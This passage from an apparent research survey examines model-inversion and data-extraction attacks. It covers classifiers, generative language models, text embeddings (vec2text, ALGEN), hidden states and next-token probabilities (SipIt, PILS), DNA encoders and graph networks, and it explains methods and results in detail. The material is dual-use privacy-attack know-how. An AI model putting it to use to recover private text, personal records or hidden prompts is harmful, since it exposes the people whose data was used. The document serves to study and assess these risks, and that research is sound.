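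The researchers limited the search to ten digits or twelve colours instead of a full vocabulary. Ten digits allow only 10,000 four-digit PINs, so an attacker who holds the model could run all of them and keep the one with the lowest loss. Parikh and colleagues don't report doing this, though it would have shown whether trials failed because the search missed the right PIN or because the model didn't give that PIN the lowest loss. The attack's accuracy fell to nearly zero when they trained the model with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) or stopped training early, and many developers do both anyway.

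### Steering a language model with the classifier's score

Unlike canary extraction, which fills in missing words, *Text Revealer* tries to produce whole sentences from only a label. It is the closest text counterpart to the generator attacks on faces. Its generator is GPT-2, an open language model that writes text one token at a time.

The attacker first collects public text from the same domain as the private data, fine-tunes GPT-2 on it, and extracts frequent phrases to serve as openings. One such opening is "if i could give this place 0 star". GPT-2 then continues the phrase while the attacker adjusts its hidden state, the vector from which it computes the next token. Each adjustment Δh lowers the target classifier's loss for the chosen label:

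minimize over Δh: −log p(label | text generated from h + Δh)

GPT-2's hidden state is continuous, so the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to it, and the model turns any such state into real tokens. GPT-2 plays roughly the same role for sentences as a face generator does for pictures.

Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar attacked classifiers built on BERT, a language model from Google that reads a whole passage at once. They used two datasets: Emotion, which has short sentences with six labels such as joy and anger, and Yelp reviews, which average 134 tokens and are rated from one to five stars. They compared their attack with a direct search over embeddings and with text that GPT-2 generated from the same openings without feedback from the target model. They measured recovery as the share of words in the private data, excluding very common ones, that appeared in the reconstructions.

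| Method | Emotion: recovery | Emotion: attack accuracy | Yelp: recovery | Yelp: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 34.33% | 73.90% | 75.56% | 21.29% |
| GPT-2 without the target model | 59.42% | 73.65% | 73.22% | 22.16% |
| Text Revealer | 67.76% | 85.54% | 84.29% | 34.22% |

The high recovery figures mean little. On Yelp, the embedding search recovered slightly more of the private vocabulary than fluent GPT-2 text did, even though its output was, by the researchers' own account, word salad. Any large enough set of restaurant reviews will contain most of the words in another set.

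Attack accuracy is more informative. With five star ratings, random guessing would score 20%. Text Revealer reached 34%, but only with both the feedback and the opening phrases. Accuracy was 22% without feedback, and it fell to 17.6%, below chance, when the researchers cut each opening to its first 30%. Many of the openings probably partly give away the rating, as "0 star" does. The public text was also about as similar to the private text as it could be, because the researchers split one dataset at random into 80% public and 20% private.

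The paper's examples don't support the claim of private text reconstruction in its title. For the private sentence "i feel blessed amazed and yes very excited", the closest reconstruction was "i feel blessed and grateful for the amazing new life". The researchers found such pairs by searching the private data for the sentence that shared the longest run of words with each reconstruction. The two sentences share a mood and a stock opening, but neither reveals anything about the other's author.

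### What a label can reveal about a sentence

A better search might not have helped much. Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar also replaced the hidden-state steering with Gumbel-softmax, a version of the relaxation above that adds random noise to the weights. Attack accuracy on Yelp was 33.49%, against 34.22% with steering. Two quite different search methods had similar accuracy, which suggests that the limit is the information in the classifier's score.

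All the training pictures in a face class show the same person, so whatever the classifier learns about the class is about that person, and even a class representative breaches their privacy. The five-star class holds thousands of reviews by thousands of people. The reviews share enthusiasm, and a good classifier learns to ignore the rest, such as who ate where and with whom. An attacker who finds the ideal five-star review therefore learns about a typical happy customer, not a particular one.

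The same pattern appears in versions of each attack that ignore the target model. For faces, such a version scored 0%. On the Emotion dataset, GPT-2 scored 73.65%, because the way people express emotions such as joy in writing is common knowledge.

How much inversion reveals about a person depends more on the classifier's labels than on whether its data is text. A classifier trained to recognise who wrote a message would have one person per class, and inverting it might well expose each person's habits of phrasing. But text classifiers tend to have labels that don't identify anyone, like the "cat" class in a picture classifier, so inverting them reveals little.

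If the argument is right, a classifier should leak a particular word only when its label depends on that word. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) came close to testing this directly in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*. They fine-tuned BERT to predict which of 100 Reddit forums a post came from, and planted a canary of ten random words 100 times in the rarest forum. The attacker knew the first words of the canary and saw only the model's score for each label. To find the next word, the attacker added each word in the vocabulary in turn and ranked the words by the resulting score for the correct forum.

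The attack did not work at first because, after seven to nine words, the model already predicted the forum with high confidence, and the score was nearly the same whichever word came next. The researchers then planted "supporting" canaries in other forums, with the same opening but different endings, so that the ending decided the label. They counted a success when the right word was among the 100 best guesses out of about 17,000, which happens by chance 0.6% of the time. They recovered the last word in 10% of runs without supporting canaries, about 50% with them in one other forum, and 80% with one in every other forum, or 90% after a small correction for common words. Even with supporting canaries, they recovered the last two words together in only 20% to 30% of runs, and the last three in none.

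Elmahdy and Salem (2023), in *Deconstructing Classifiers*, sped up the search with white-box access. They replaced the fine-tuned BERT's classification layer with the original layer that predicts missing words, and used its predictions as candidates. They then ranked these candidates by the classifier's loss. An attacker would still have had to go through long lists. For a Yelp classifier trained with five copies of "My social security number is 1974", the year ranked about 547th, compared with 2,861st when the attacker tried the entire vocabulary. With 100 copies, it ranked about 158th. The words that ranked near the top were mostly ones that any language model would predict, such as the last word of "King James is the best". Here too, planting sentences that differed only in the year and carried different labels made recovery much easier.

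The canaries of Parikh and colleagues fit this argument less well. "My pin code is" should be enough to identify the intent, whatever digits follow, yet the attack found the digits in up to half the trials. Repetition must have left a trace of the exact string in the loss, beyond what the label required. But the labels were unusual, since the digits were tagged "canary" and the sentence had its own intent, "PinIntent". If no other training sentence shared those labels, as is probably the case, the class consisted of a single sentence repeated up to a thousand times, much as a face class consists of one person.

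### Later work on classifiers

Attacks on text classifiers have had few direct successors. *Text Revealer* is still the standard example in the survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) and in the overview of text attacks in *Beyond Homophily* (2026). The other inversion attacks in that overview mostly work from embeddings or generated output.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, gave up on generating text altogether. They argue that backpropagating to the input "is not possible with discrete language data", which is true of tokens though not of their embeddings. Their attacker instead picks existing public documents, and needs the parameters of a model both before fine-tuning (θ₀) and after it (θ_f). Training on a sentence x pushes the parameters in some direction g(x), so the attacker looks for a set B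 of public sentences whose combined push points from the old parameters to the new:

maximize over B: Σ g(x) · (θ_f − θ₀), summed over x in B

A greedy search adds sentences one at a time, and the fine-tuned model labels them. In one test, the private model sorted news articles into four topics. The attack picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and a new model trained on them reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for random passages and 88% for the real training data.

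That makes the attack useful for copying the model's abilities, but much less useful for recovering the private articles. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between embeddings of the chosen passages and embeddings of the true data, and found it was 1.07, against 1.11 for random passages. The attack had found text that could train a model on the same four topics. It could locate real training examples only when they were already in the public pool.

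Recent evidence also suggests that discreteness alone is a manageable obstacle. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a search over embeddings for text that GPT-2 has processed. The search stays continuous until the end, when it picks a token. The attacker then recomputes the loss with that token to check whether the recovery was correct. In the three-word example above, the loss would have jumped from 0 to 1.93, exposing the mistake. The search recovered content words almost perfectly and failed mainly on common words like "the", whose embeddings lie close together. But the attacker had the model's last-layer hidden states for the secret text, a far richer signal than a label, which the next section discusses.

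### Sampling a model that writes text

An attacker who wants the training text of a generative language model rarely needs this kind of search. Such a model is trained to predict every next token of its training text, so it learns to produce the exact wording, whereas a classifier is trained to predict only one label per passage. A generative model also outputs text, which the attacker can read directly without inverting anything. In the terms of the image attacks, the target model serves as its own generator.

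The usual method, training-data extraction, is to sample from the model, often after giving it the beginning of a document, and look for memorized strings. The probability of a continuation y₁ … yₙ after a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If a model has memorized a 50-token passage and gives each token a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.5 per token, which is still a confident prediction, the passage would appear about once in 10¹⁵ samples. Memorized strings therefore stand out, and the attacker finds them one token at a time instead of searching all 10⁴⁴ sequences.

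The measured share of extractable text depends on the criterion used. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training set. They counted a passage as extractable if the model would continue it correctly at least once in 1,000 samples. By that standard, 1.42% of passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable with a few small differences allowed.

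Short matches are weak evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared training passages with similar ones that the model could not have seen. OLMo 2 32B exactly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from its training data, but it also completed 1.84% of those from unseen text, which it could only have predicted. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore not evidence of memorization. A model can also memorize text that sampling will practically never produce. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, some 50-token passages from books had probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁷, which were still too high for unseen text, so the model had memorized something of them.

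Extraction also gives the attacker limited control over which text comes back. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models against their complete training data. In three of four pairings of model and training data, sampling with no prompt reproduced about as much training text as prompting with the first 50 tokens of a training document, or more. Most of it was frequently repeated text, such as software licences, code and templates. Prompting with everyday sentences reproduced far less. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models also produce near-verbatim passages too long to be coincidence.

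*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) describes a targeted attack that recovers personal information from generative models fine-tuned on proprietary data. Attackers who knew some facts about a person could recover the rest more easily, even without the opening words of that person's record.

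## Text from embeddings and hidden states: recovering exact wording

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can test whether a guess at it is exactly right. An attacker who has the embedding of a private sentence and can run the encoder that produced it can embed a guess and compare the two vectors. They agree up to rounding error if the guess is right, and almost always differ measurably if one surname is wrong. Images rarely allow such a test, because countless images that differ faintly from the private one in a few pixels have nearly the same embedding. A close match therefore shows only that the reconstruction resembles the original.

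The test doesn't help an attacker who guesses at random, because there are about 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token texts. The attacker needs a way to find good guesses quickly.

### Predicting words, then sentences

The first attacks on sentence embeddings, from 2020, predicted which words a sentence contained but not their order. Li, Xu and Song (2023) objected in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* that even a perfect prediction of the words "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" does not show who likes whom. A set of words also omits repetitions, and the predicted sets consisted mainly of very common words.

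Li and colleagues' own attack, GEIA, uses the one-pass type of decoder described earlier, trained on sentences similar to the private ones. The decoder is GPT-2, which takes the embedding in place of its first input token and writes a whole sentence with the words in order. They scored the recovered words by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of true words found. On casual conversations, GEIA scored 53% to 63% across five encoders, while the better of two word-set predictors scored 36% to 41%. On Wikipedia sentences, the gap was only a few points.

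Many encoders compute one vector per token and then average them, a step known as pooling. Li and colleagues thought this made a perfect inverse impossible, because different lists of numbers can have the same average, as (1, 3) and (2, 2) do. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) repeats the argument. But the attacker only has to tell apart the vectors that actual texts produce, and there are comparatively few of those. Choosing 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 476 bits, while an embedding of 768 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, can hold 24,576. That is enough capacity for every 32-token text to have its own embedding, though two texts could still share one by coincidence.

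### vec2text: guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, combined a decoder with the test. In their method, vec2text, the attacker looks for the text x whose embedding φ(x) points in the same direction as the stolen embedding e:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The attacker needs black-box access to the encoder φ. To prepare, the attacker embeds several million public passages and trains two models on them.

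The first model, a one-pass decoder, produces an initial guess. The attacker embeds that guess and gives the second model, the corrector, four inputs: the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. The corrector writes a revised text, which the attacker embeds to start the next round, for up to 50 rounds. The corrector is trained on only one correction, from the first guess to the true text, but it can be applied repeatedly to its own output.

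Beam search makes the loop more thorough. The attacker keeps several revisions per round instead of one, has the corrector revise each in several ways, and carries forward the results whose embeddings are closest to the stolen embedding.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the loop with a sentence from Wikipedia about the German painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town, with a cosine of 0.85. The second had the right month and year but the wrong day, and gave the town as "Egeland", with a cosine of 0.99. The third had every fact right but lacked one comma. The fourth added the comma, and the cosine reached 1.00.

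The table gives the share of texts that vec2text recovered word for word:

| Encoder and text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0.0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0.0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

GTR-base is an open encoder for text search. On the same 32-token texts, GEIA's decoder and a word-set predictor recovered none exactly.

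Most of the success comes from comparing the embedding of the latest guess with the stolen vector. Morris and colleagues trained another corrector that could edit the text but never saw the embedding of its latest guess. After 50 rounds without beam search, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, against 52.0% for the full corrector in the same test. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. After 20 rounds, exact recovery was 50.0% when starting from random tokens and 51.6% when starting from the decoder's guess.

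They also tested the attack on 32-token extracts from clinical notes in which fake names replaced the real ones. It recovered 89% of full names but reproduced only 26% of the extracts exactly. Some of the errors were small but still mattered, such as changing the patient's name from Rhona Arntson to Rhona Arpson.

Attacks on the text classifiers discussed earlier recovered little more than a mood or a star rating, although the inputs were just as discrete. An embedding gives the attacker a more specific signal, because it is computed from one text and is meant to distinguish that text from others.

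### Repeating the attack, and trying newer encoders

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran vec2text using the trained models its developers had released. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token texts embedded with GTR-base, slightly more than the original study. For ada-002 at about 81 tokens, they recovered 8.1%, almost the same as the original study.

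At 32 tokens, however, they recovered only 4.8% of ada-002 texts, compared with 60.9% in the original. The model trained for that length was not public, so they used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. Each inversion model worked best on texts as long as those it had trained on. On other kinds of text, several of their scores were well below the published ones. They suspect this is due to different model versions and to samples as small as 90 texts in the original.

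The researchers also tested the attack on passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three strengths. The attack on ada-002 embeddings exactly recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, although it had not been trained on passwords. An embedding can therefore preserve spelling as well as meaning. The attack on GTR-base recovered no passwords, and the researchers could not establish why.

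Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text to two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained a decoder and a corrector for each encoder on about 8.8 million web passages, which took roughly 770 GPU-hours in total. They then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long, with up to five rounds of correction and no beam search. A reconstruction counted as exact if it matched apart from capitals and surrounding spaces:

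| Category | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts are prompts that contain words such as "symptom" or "doctor", and none is a patient record. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrasing ("What are the symptoms of …") made them easier to recover. They did not test how well the text could be guessed without the embedding, so the results do not separate what the attacks learned from the vector from what a language model would have predicted anyway. They also trained each attack only once, and did not count how many names, numbers or other sensitive details the attacks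 recovered.

The figures also don't show the most that an attacker could recover. GTR-base yielded 92% of texts in 2023 but at most 14.8% here, and the weaker search is one obvious reason. Another may be that the attack was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens but tested on texts of perhaps 12 to 20. The same kind of mismatch hurt the 2025 reproduction. Nor do the figures show that longer vectors leak more. text-embedding-3-small has the longest vectors of the three encoders and leaked the most, but the encoders differ in many other ways.

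Long texts are still hard to recover verbatim. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with eight billion parameters to accept the embedding of a clinical trial abstract as part of its prompt and write out the abstract, which averages 304 tokens. The embeddings of the output and the original had an average cosine of 0.87, against 0.82 for the best version of vec2text. This measures shared meaning but is a poor test of exact wording. The first guess about Nabo Gass had a cosine of 0.85 despite giving the wrong birthplace, though under a different encoder.

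### Attacks that need few leaked pairs, or none

vec2text needs millions of texts paired with embeddings from the target encoder. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, cut that to a thousand or fewer by moving most of the training to the attacker's own encoder. The attacker trains a decoder on 150,000 public sentences and their embeddings under this local encoder, without touching the target. What remains is to translate target embeddings into local ones. For a small set of leaked texts, the attacker knows the target embeddings, which form the rows of a matrix E_V, and can compute the local embeddings E_A. The translation is the matrix W that minimizes the squared error between E_V W and E_A:

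W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

The attacker multiplies each stolen embedding by W and passes the result to the local decoder. No training takes place at this stage, since W comes from a single calculation. (With fewer pairs than the embedding has dimensions, the inverse does not exist, and the attacker uses its standard substitute, the pseudoinverse.)

Chen and colleagues scored reconstructions from 0 to 100 by Rouge-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored 38 to 46 on six encoders, including two of OpenAI's. With the same pairs, vec2text scored below 18 on the four open encoders. The decoder limits the attack more than the translation does, because it scored only 54 even on embeddings from the local encoder, which need no translating.

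The paper also reports that one leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, with a Rouge-L of about 10. Random embeddings scored 7. The formula explains why the gain is so small. With a single pair, the target embedding v and the local embedding a, W turns any stolen embedding e into

eW = (e·v / ‖v‖²) · a

With one pair, every stolen embedding becomes a multiple of the same vector a, so the decoder receives almost nothing that distinguishes one secret text from another. Thirty pairs provide up to thirty directions, and the score rises above 20.

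ALGEN produces text close to the original but, unlike vec2text, doesn't check its output against the target encoder. Other attacks make this check without the training. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, in which a general language model proposes candidate texts and the attacker steers the search by how close each candidate's embedding is to the stolen one. ZSinvert works on any encoder the attacker can query, but it recovers the key meaning of texts, a weaker result than vec2text's word-for-word recovery.

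Zero2Text, from 2026, also starts without leaked pairs. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, describe how it works. A language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker embeds them with a local encoder. A linear map then converts the local embeddings a into estimates of the target's embeddings v, so that the attacker can score candidates against the stolen vector. The attacker learns this map during the attack by ridge regression, which has the form

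minimize over W: Σ ‖aᵢW − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, which keeps the fit stable when there are few pairs. Each output from the target encoder adds a pair, so the map improves as the attack proceeds. The map goes in the opposite direction from ALGEN's, which translates target embeddings into local ones.

An attacker who cannot query the encoder needs leaked pairs of texts and their embeddings. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) uses a small set of these pairs to train a stand-in for the target encoder, then attacks the stand-in. Raelijohn and colleagues report that it achieved a Rouge-L score of 22 on one dataset of OpenAI embeddings, compared with 14 for GEIA.

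All the attacks that query the encoder assume the attacker knows which encoder is in use. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker can work this out from a search system's results. The attacker sends a query to the system, runs the same query through each candidate encoder on the same public documents, and rules out every candidate that retrieves a different set. Odd queries, such as random strings of letters, can separate the candidates well.

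### Hidden states: one token at a time

A language model computes a hidden state at every position in a prompt, and an attacker may obtain all of them, for instance from a leaked cache or from a service that splits a model between several computers. In models that generate text, each hidden state depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt from left to right, one token at a time.

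*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) gives an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt's exact wording from its hidden states. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The attacker computes the first hidden state that each token would produce and finds that only "a" matches the stolen one. The attacker then computes the second hidden state for "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that only "a b" matches. The attacker needs the model's parameters to run these trials.

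Recovering the text one token at a time takes at most T × V checks for T tokens and a vocabulary of V. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 need at most 10 × 30,000 = 300,000 checks, although there are about 5.9 × 10⁴⁴ possible sequences. Each match settles one position, so the number of options at each position is added to the total instead of multiplying it.

The method only works if different tokens always produce different hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues prove the stronger result that two different prompts almost never share even the hidden state at their last position. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective.

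The proof takes two different prompts s and s′ and asks for which parameters θ their last hidden states r coincide. It looks at the squared distance between them:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The operations in such a model are real-analytic, meaning that near any point a convergent power series describes them exactly. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For example, (θ − 2)² is zero only at θ = 2, and a random draw of θ has probability zero of hitting that point. The difference between the two prompts' hidden states is a real-analytic function of the parameters. The proof gives one parameter setting where the hidden states differ, so this function is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialized parameters therefore give the two prompts different hidden states with probability one. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so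 the same holds for all pairs at once.

Randomly initialized parameters avoid the rare bad settings with probability one, and they still do after any finite number of training steps. The researchers show that this holds because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend regions of parameter space but, outside a set of volume zero, cannot flatten them.

The theorem applies only if the model generates text from left to right, its components are real-analytic, its starting parameters come from a continuous distribution, and the step sizes in training lie between 0 and 1. It fails if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings, and it does not cover rounding, whether to small integers or in ordinary computer arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions directly, comparing about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models. They found none, and they also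 found none in models with parameters rounded to four or eight bits.

SipIt uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to test first, so in practice it finds each token long before it has tried the whole vocabulary. In four-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered every token after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 and 270 candidates. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens given to GPT-2, it was right every time and took 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. It also tolerates some noise, because the true token is still the nearest if the stolen hidden state is off by less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens.

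*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* shows that an attack loses accuracy and speed by testing real tokens less often. Its attack on GPT-2 keeps the search continuous and tests real tokens only at the end. When it could test up to 2,000 nearby tokens at the end of each search, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps, it recovered 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, this stronger version recovered 96% at about 31 seconds per token, while SipIt recovered 100% at 0.65 seconds per token.

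SipIt is faster because it tests a real token at every step and stops at the first match. The continuous search can run to its limit refining a vector even when the right token was already nearby. Its errors are easy to detect, however, because by the end of a prompt the accumulated mismatch after a wrong token is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery.

### Why a unique answer can still be hard to find

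SipIt needs the hidden state at every position. With only the last one, the theorem still guarantees a single matching prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to find it efficiently.

In the three-word example, an attacker with both hidden states tests three candidates for the first token and then three for the second, six checks at most. An attacker with only the average of the two states can't identify the first token separately, because the second also affects the average, and may have to test all nine pairs. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, having only the average raises the worst case from 300,000 checks to 5.9 × 10⁴⁴.

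The theorem is also limited to the last hidden state of left-to-right models, so it does not cover encoders that read in both directions and average their hidden states. Vec2text's developers saw no sign of collisions for the encoders they attacked, but their evidence is limited to the texts they tried.

A representation can be unique to its input and still be hard to invert. Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme example. They turn a file into a short fingerprint that in practice no other file shares, but an attacker can do little better than try candidate files, because a nearly correct file has a completely different fingerprint. Embeddings are easier to invert because encoders are trained to place similar texts close together, which also makes embeddings useful for search. The embedding of a nearly correct guess therefore has a high cosine similarity to the target embedding, and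 the corrector uses that to improve the guess.

Pooling over short stretches of text lies between the two cases. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) tested an encoder that returns one vector for every four tokens, and recovered no meaningful wording from the vectors. But the encoder also added noise to them, so pooling may have contributed little to the failure.

### Prompts from next-token probabilities

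Some services hide the hidden states but return the probabilities of possible next tokens. These can reveal nearly as much. A language model multiplies its final hidden state h by a vector wᵢ for each token i, and converts the results into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

The denominator is the same for every token. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between token i and a fixed reference token r cancels it:

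log(pᵢ / p_r) = (wᵢ − w_r)·h

The right-hand side is a linear function of h. For example, suppose the hidden state h is (0.7, −0.4) and three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their probabilities are 0.547, 0.182 and 0.271. The log-ratios of the first two to the third are 0.70 and −0.40, which are the two entries of h. In general, if h has D entries, D + 1 suitable probabilities determine it up to a fixed linear transformation, even if the attacker does not know the vectors wᵢ.

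*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to recover hidden prompts. Earlier attacks gave an inversion model the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, more than 100,000 numbers for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only for the first token the target model generated. The log-ratios compress these probabilities to an estimated 4,600 numbers without losing information, so the new attack, PILS, can include many generated tokens. Later tokens help because a model may not use some detail of the prompt until well into its answer. The attacker trains an encoder-decoder model on two million known prompts to reconstruct the prompt from the sequence of compressed states.

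In tests on Llama 2 Chat, PILS recovered 51.1% of prompts word for word using 64 generated tokens, while the best earlier method recovered 23.4%. For requests to write code, a kind of prompt the attack had not trained on, the rates were 60.5% and 16.9%. PILS did worse on conversational prompts (13.0%) and against Llama 3 Instruct, where it recovered 32.6% of prompts similar to its training data using 32 generated tokens.

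With only one generated token, PILS recovered 24.3% of the Llama 2 Chat prompts. The attacker had, in effect, one hidden state computed after the entire prompt. If the injectivity theorem applies to this model, only one prompt could have produced that state, yet the trained inversion model failed to recover about three quarters of the prompts. PILS can't confirm a guess token by token, the way SipIt does, because the attacker never sees the hidden states at the prompt's earlier positions.

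### DNA: a four-letter alphabet

If text is hard to invert because its vocabulary is large, DNA should be easy, because its sequences use only four letters. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) tested three models that researchers use to turn DNA into embeddings in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* Evo 2 reads one letter at a time, Nucleotide Transformer v2 reads mostly blocks of six letters, and DNABERT-2 reads blocks of varying length. For all three models, each embedding was the average of the tokens' hidden states.

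For each model, the researchers trained a one-pass decoder on millions of stretches of the human reference genome, from 10 to 100 letters long, and tested it on stretches from elsewhere in the genome. To measure similarity, they divided the number of single-letter edits needed to correct the reconstruction by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from one. Random guessing scored between 0.34 and 0.44.

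| Model | 10 letters | 15 letters | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.98 | above 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Evo 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 | not above 0.60 | 0.51 |

Every row uses the same alphabet, so the differences between rows come from the models. Vocabulary size does not explain them. Nucleotide Transformer v2 has 4,107 tokens and DNABERT-2 has 4,096, yet at ten letters the decoder recovered nearly everything from Nucleotide Transformer v2 and did little better than chance on DNABERT-2. The two models differ in how they divide a sequence, in training data and in size, and Kreuer and colleagues could not isolate the cause. The layer also matters, because earlier layers of DNABERT-2 were easier to invert than the last one, which supplied the embeddings in this test.

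In the ten-letter column, the decoder could have succeeded largely by memorizing sequences, because its training data contained 86% of the roughly one million (4¹⁰) possible ones. Even with that advantage, it failed on DNABERT-2. At 15 letters, the training data covered less than 0.1% of possible sequences, yet the decoder still recovered sequences from Evo 2 almost perfectly.

A small alphabet reduces the number of candidates per position, but the number of possible sequences still grows quickly with length. Seventy-four letters of DNA allow about as many sequences as ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Similarity fell steadily with length for Nucleotide Transformer v2, and for Evo 2 from 20 letters on. The researchers do not know why Evo 2 did much worse at ten letters than at 15, but they suspect the cause is how it processes the edges of very short sequences.

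Errors that would spoil a sentence matter less in DNA, because an attacker can combine many imperfect reconstructions. Kreuer and colleagues tried to identify one person among 1,000 from reconstructed 25-letter stretches of DNA, taken at places in the genome where people commonly differ. When the attacker knew the positions, 32 places were enough to identify the right person 99% of the time with Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer v2. DNABERT-2's reconstructions were poor, but 256 places were still enough. When the attacker had to work out the positions by matching reconstructions against the reference genome, the attack needed 64 places for Evo 2 and 128 for Nucleotide Transformer v2, and it stayed below 50% accuracy on DNABERT-2.

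An attacker who knows the positions and has the candidates' genomes might not need to reconstruct anything. They could embed each candidate's DNA at those positions and compare the results with the stolen vectors, which reduces the guesses to a list of 1,000 people. Kreuer and colleagues describe this attack but did not run it.

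## Graphs: searching for links that are either present or absent

An attacker who inverts a graph neural network usually starts with most of the data, whereas one who inverts a text embedding has to recover every word. If the target model sorts members of a social network into groups, the attacker may already have the member list, the public profiles (the node features) and the groups (the labels), but not know who is friends with whom. *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how such an attack could happen. A company trains a model on its users' friendships, with their permission, and sends it to customers, one of whom passes it on.

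The usual test case is Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers in seven subfields. Its features record which of 1,433 words each paper contains, and a link means that one paper cites another. The number of pairs is

N(N − 1)/2 = 2,708 × 2,707 / 2 = 3,665,278

Zhang and colleagues count 5,429 links in Cora, about 0.15% of the pairs of nodes, while *Beyond Homophily* counts 5,278. Since each pair is either linked or not, N nodes allow 2^(N(N−1)/2) different graphs. For Cora this number has more than 1.1 million digits, whereas the number of possible 64 by 64 colour pictures has fewer than 30,000.

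Labels alone cannot identify the right graph. Even if the attacker knows how many links there are, it takes about 59,000 bits to specify which 5,429 of the 3,665,278 pairs they are. The labels of 2,708 nodes, with seven possible values each, supply at most about 7,600 bits. The attacker has to get the remaining information from the node features, richer signals from the model, or assumptions about what real graphs look like.

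### Turning links into adjustable numbers

Zhang and colleagues mainly attack graph convolutional networks, a common type of graph neural network. In each layer, message passing updates the vector h of node u with the vectors of its neighbours:

h′ᵤ = ReLU( Σᵥ aᵤᵥ / √(dᵤ dᵥ) · hᵥ W )

The sum runs over all nodes, including u itself. The number aᵤᵥ is 1 if u and v are linked and 0 if not, d is a node's number of links (counting one to itself), W holds trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula also works if aᵤᵥ is a fraction, which makes the neighbour's message count for less. An attacker with white-box access can therefore let each aᵤᵥ take any value between 0 and 1 and compute how the model's loss changes with it.

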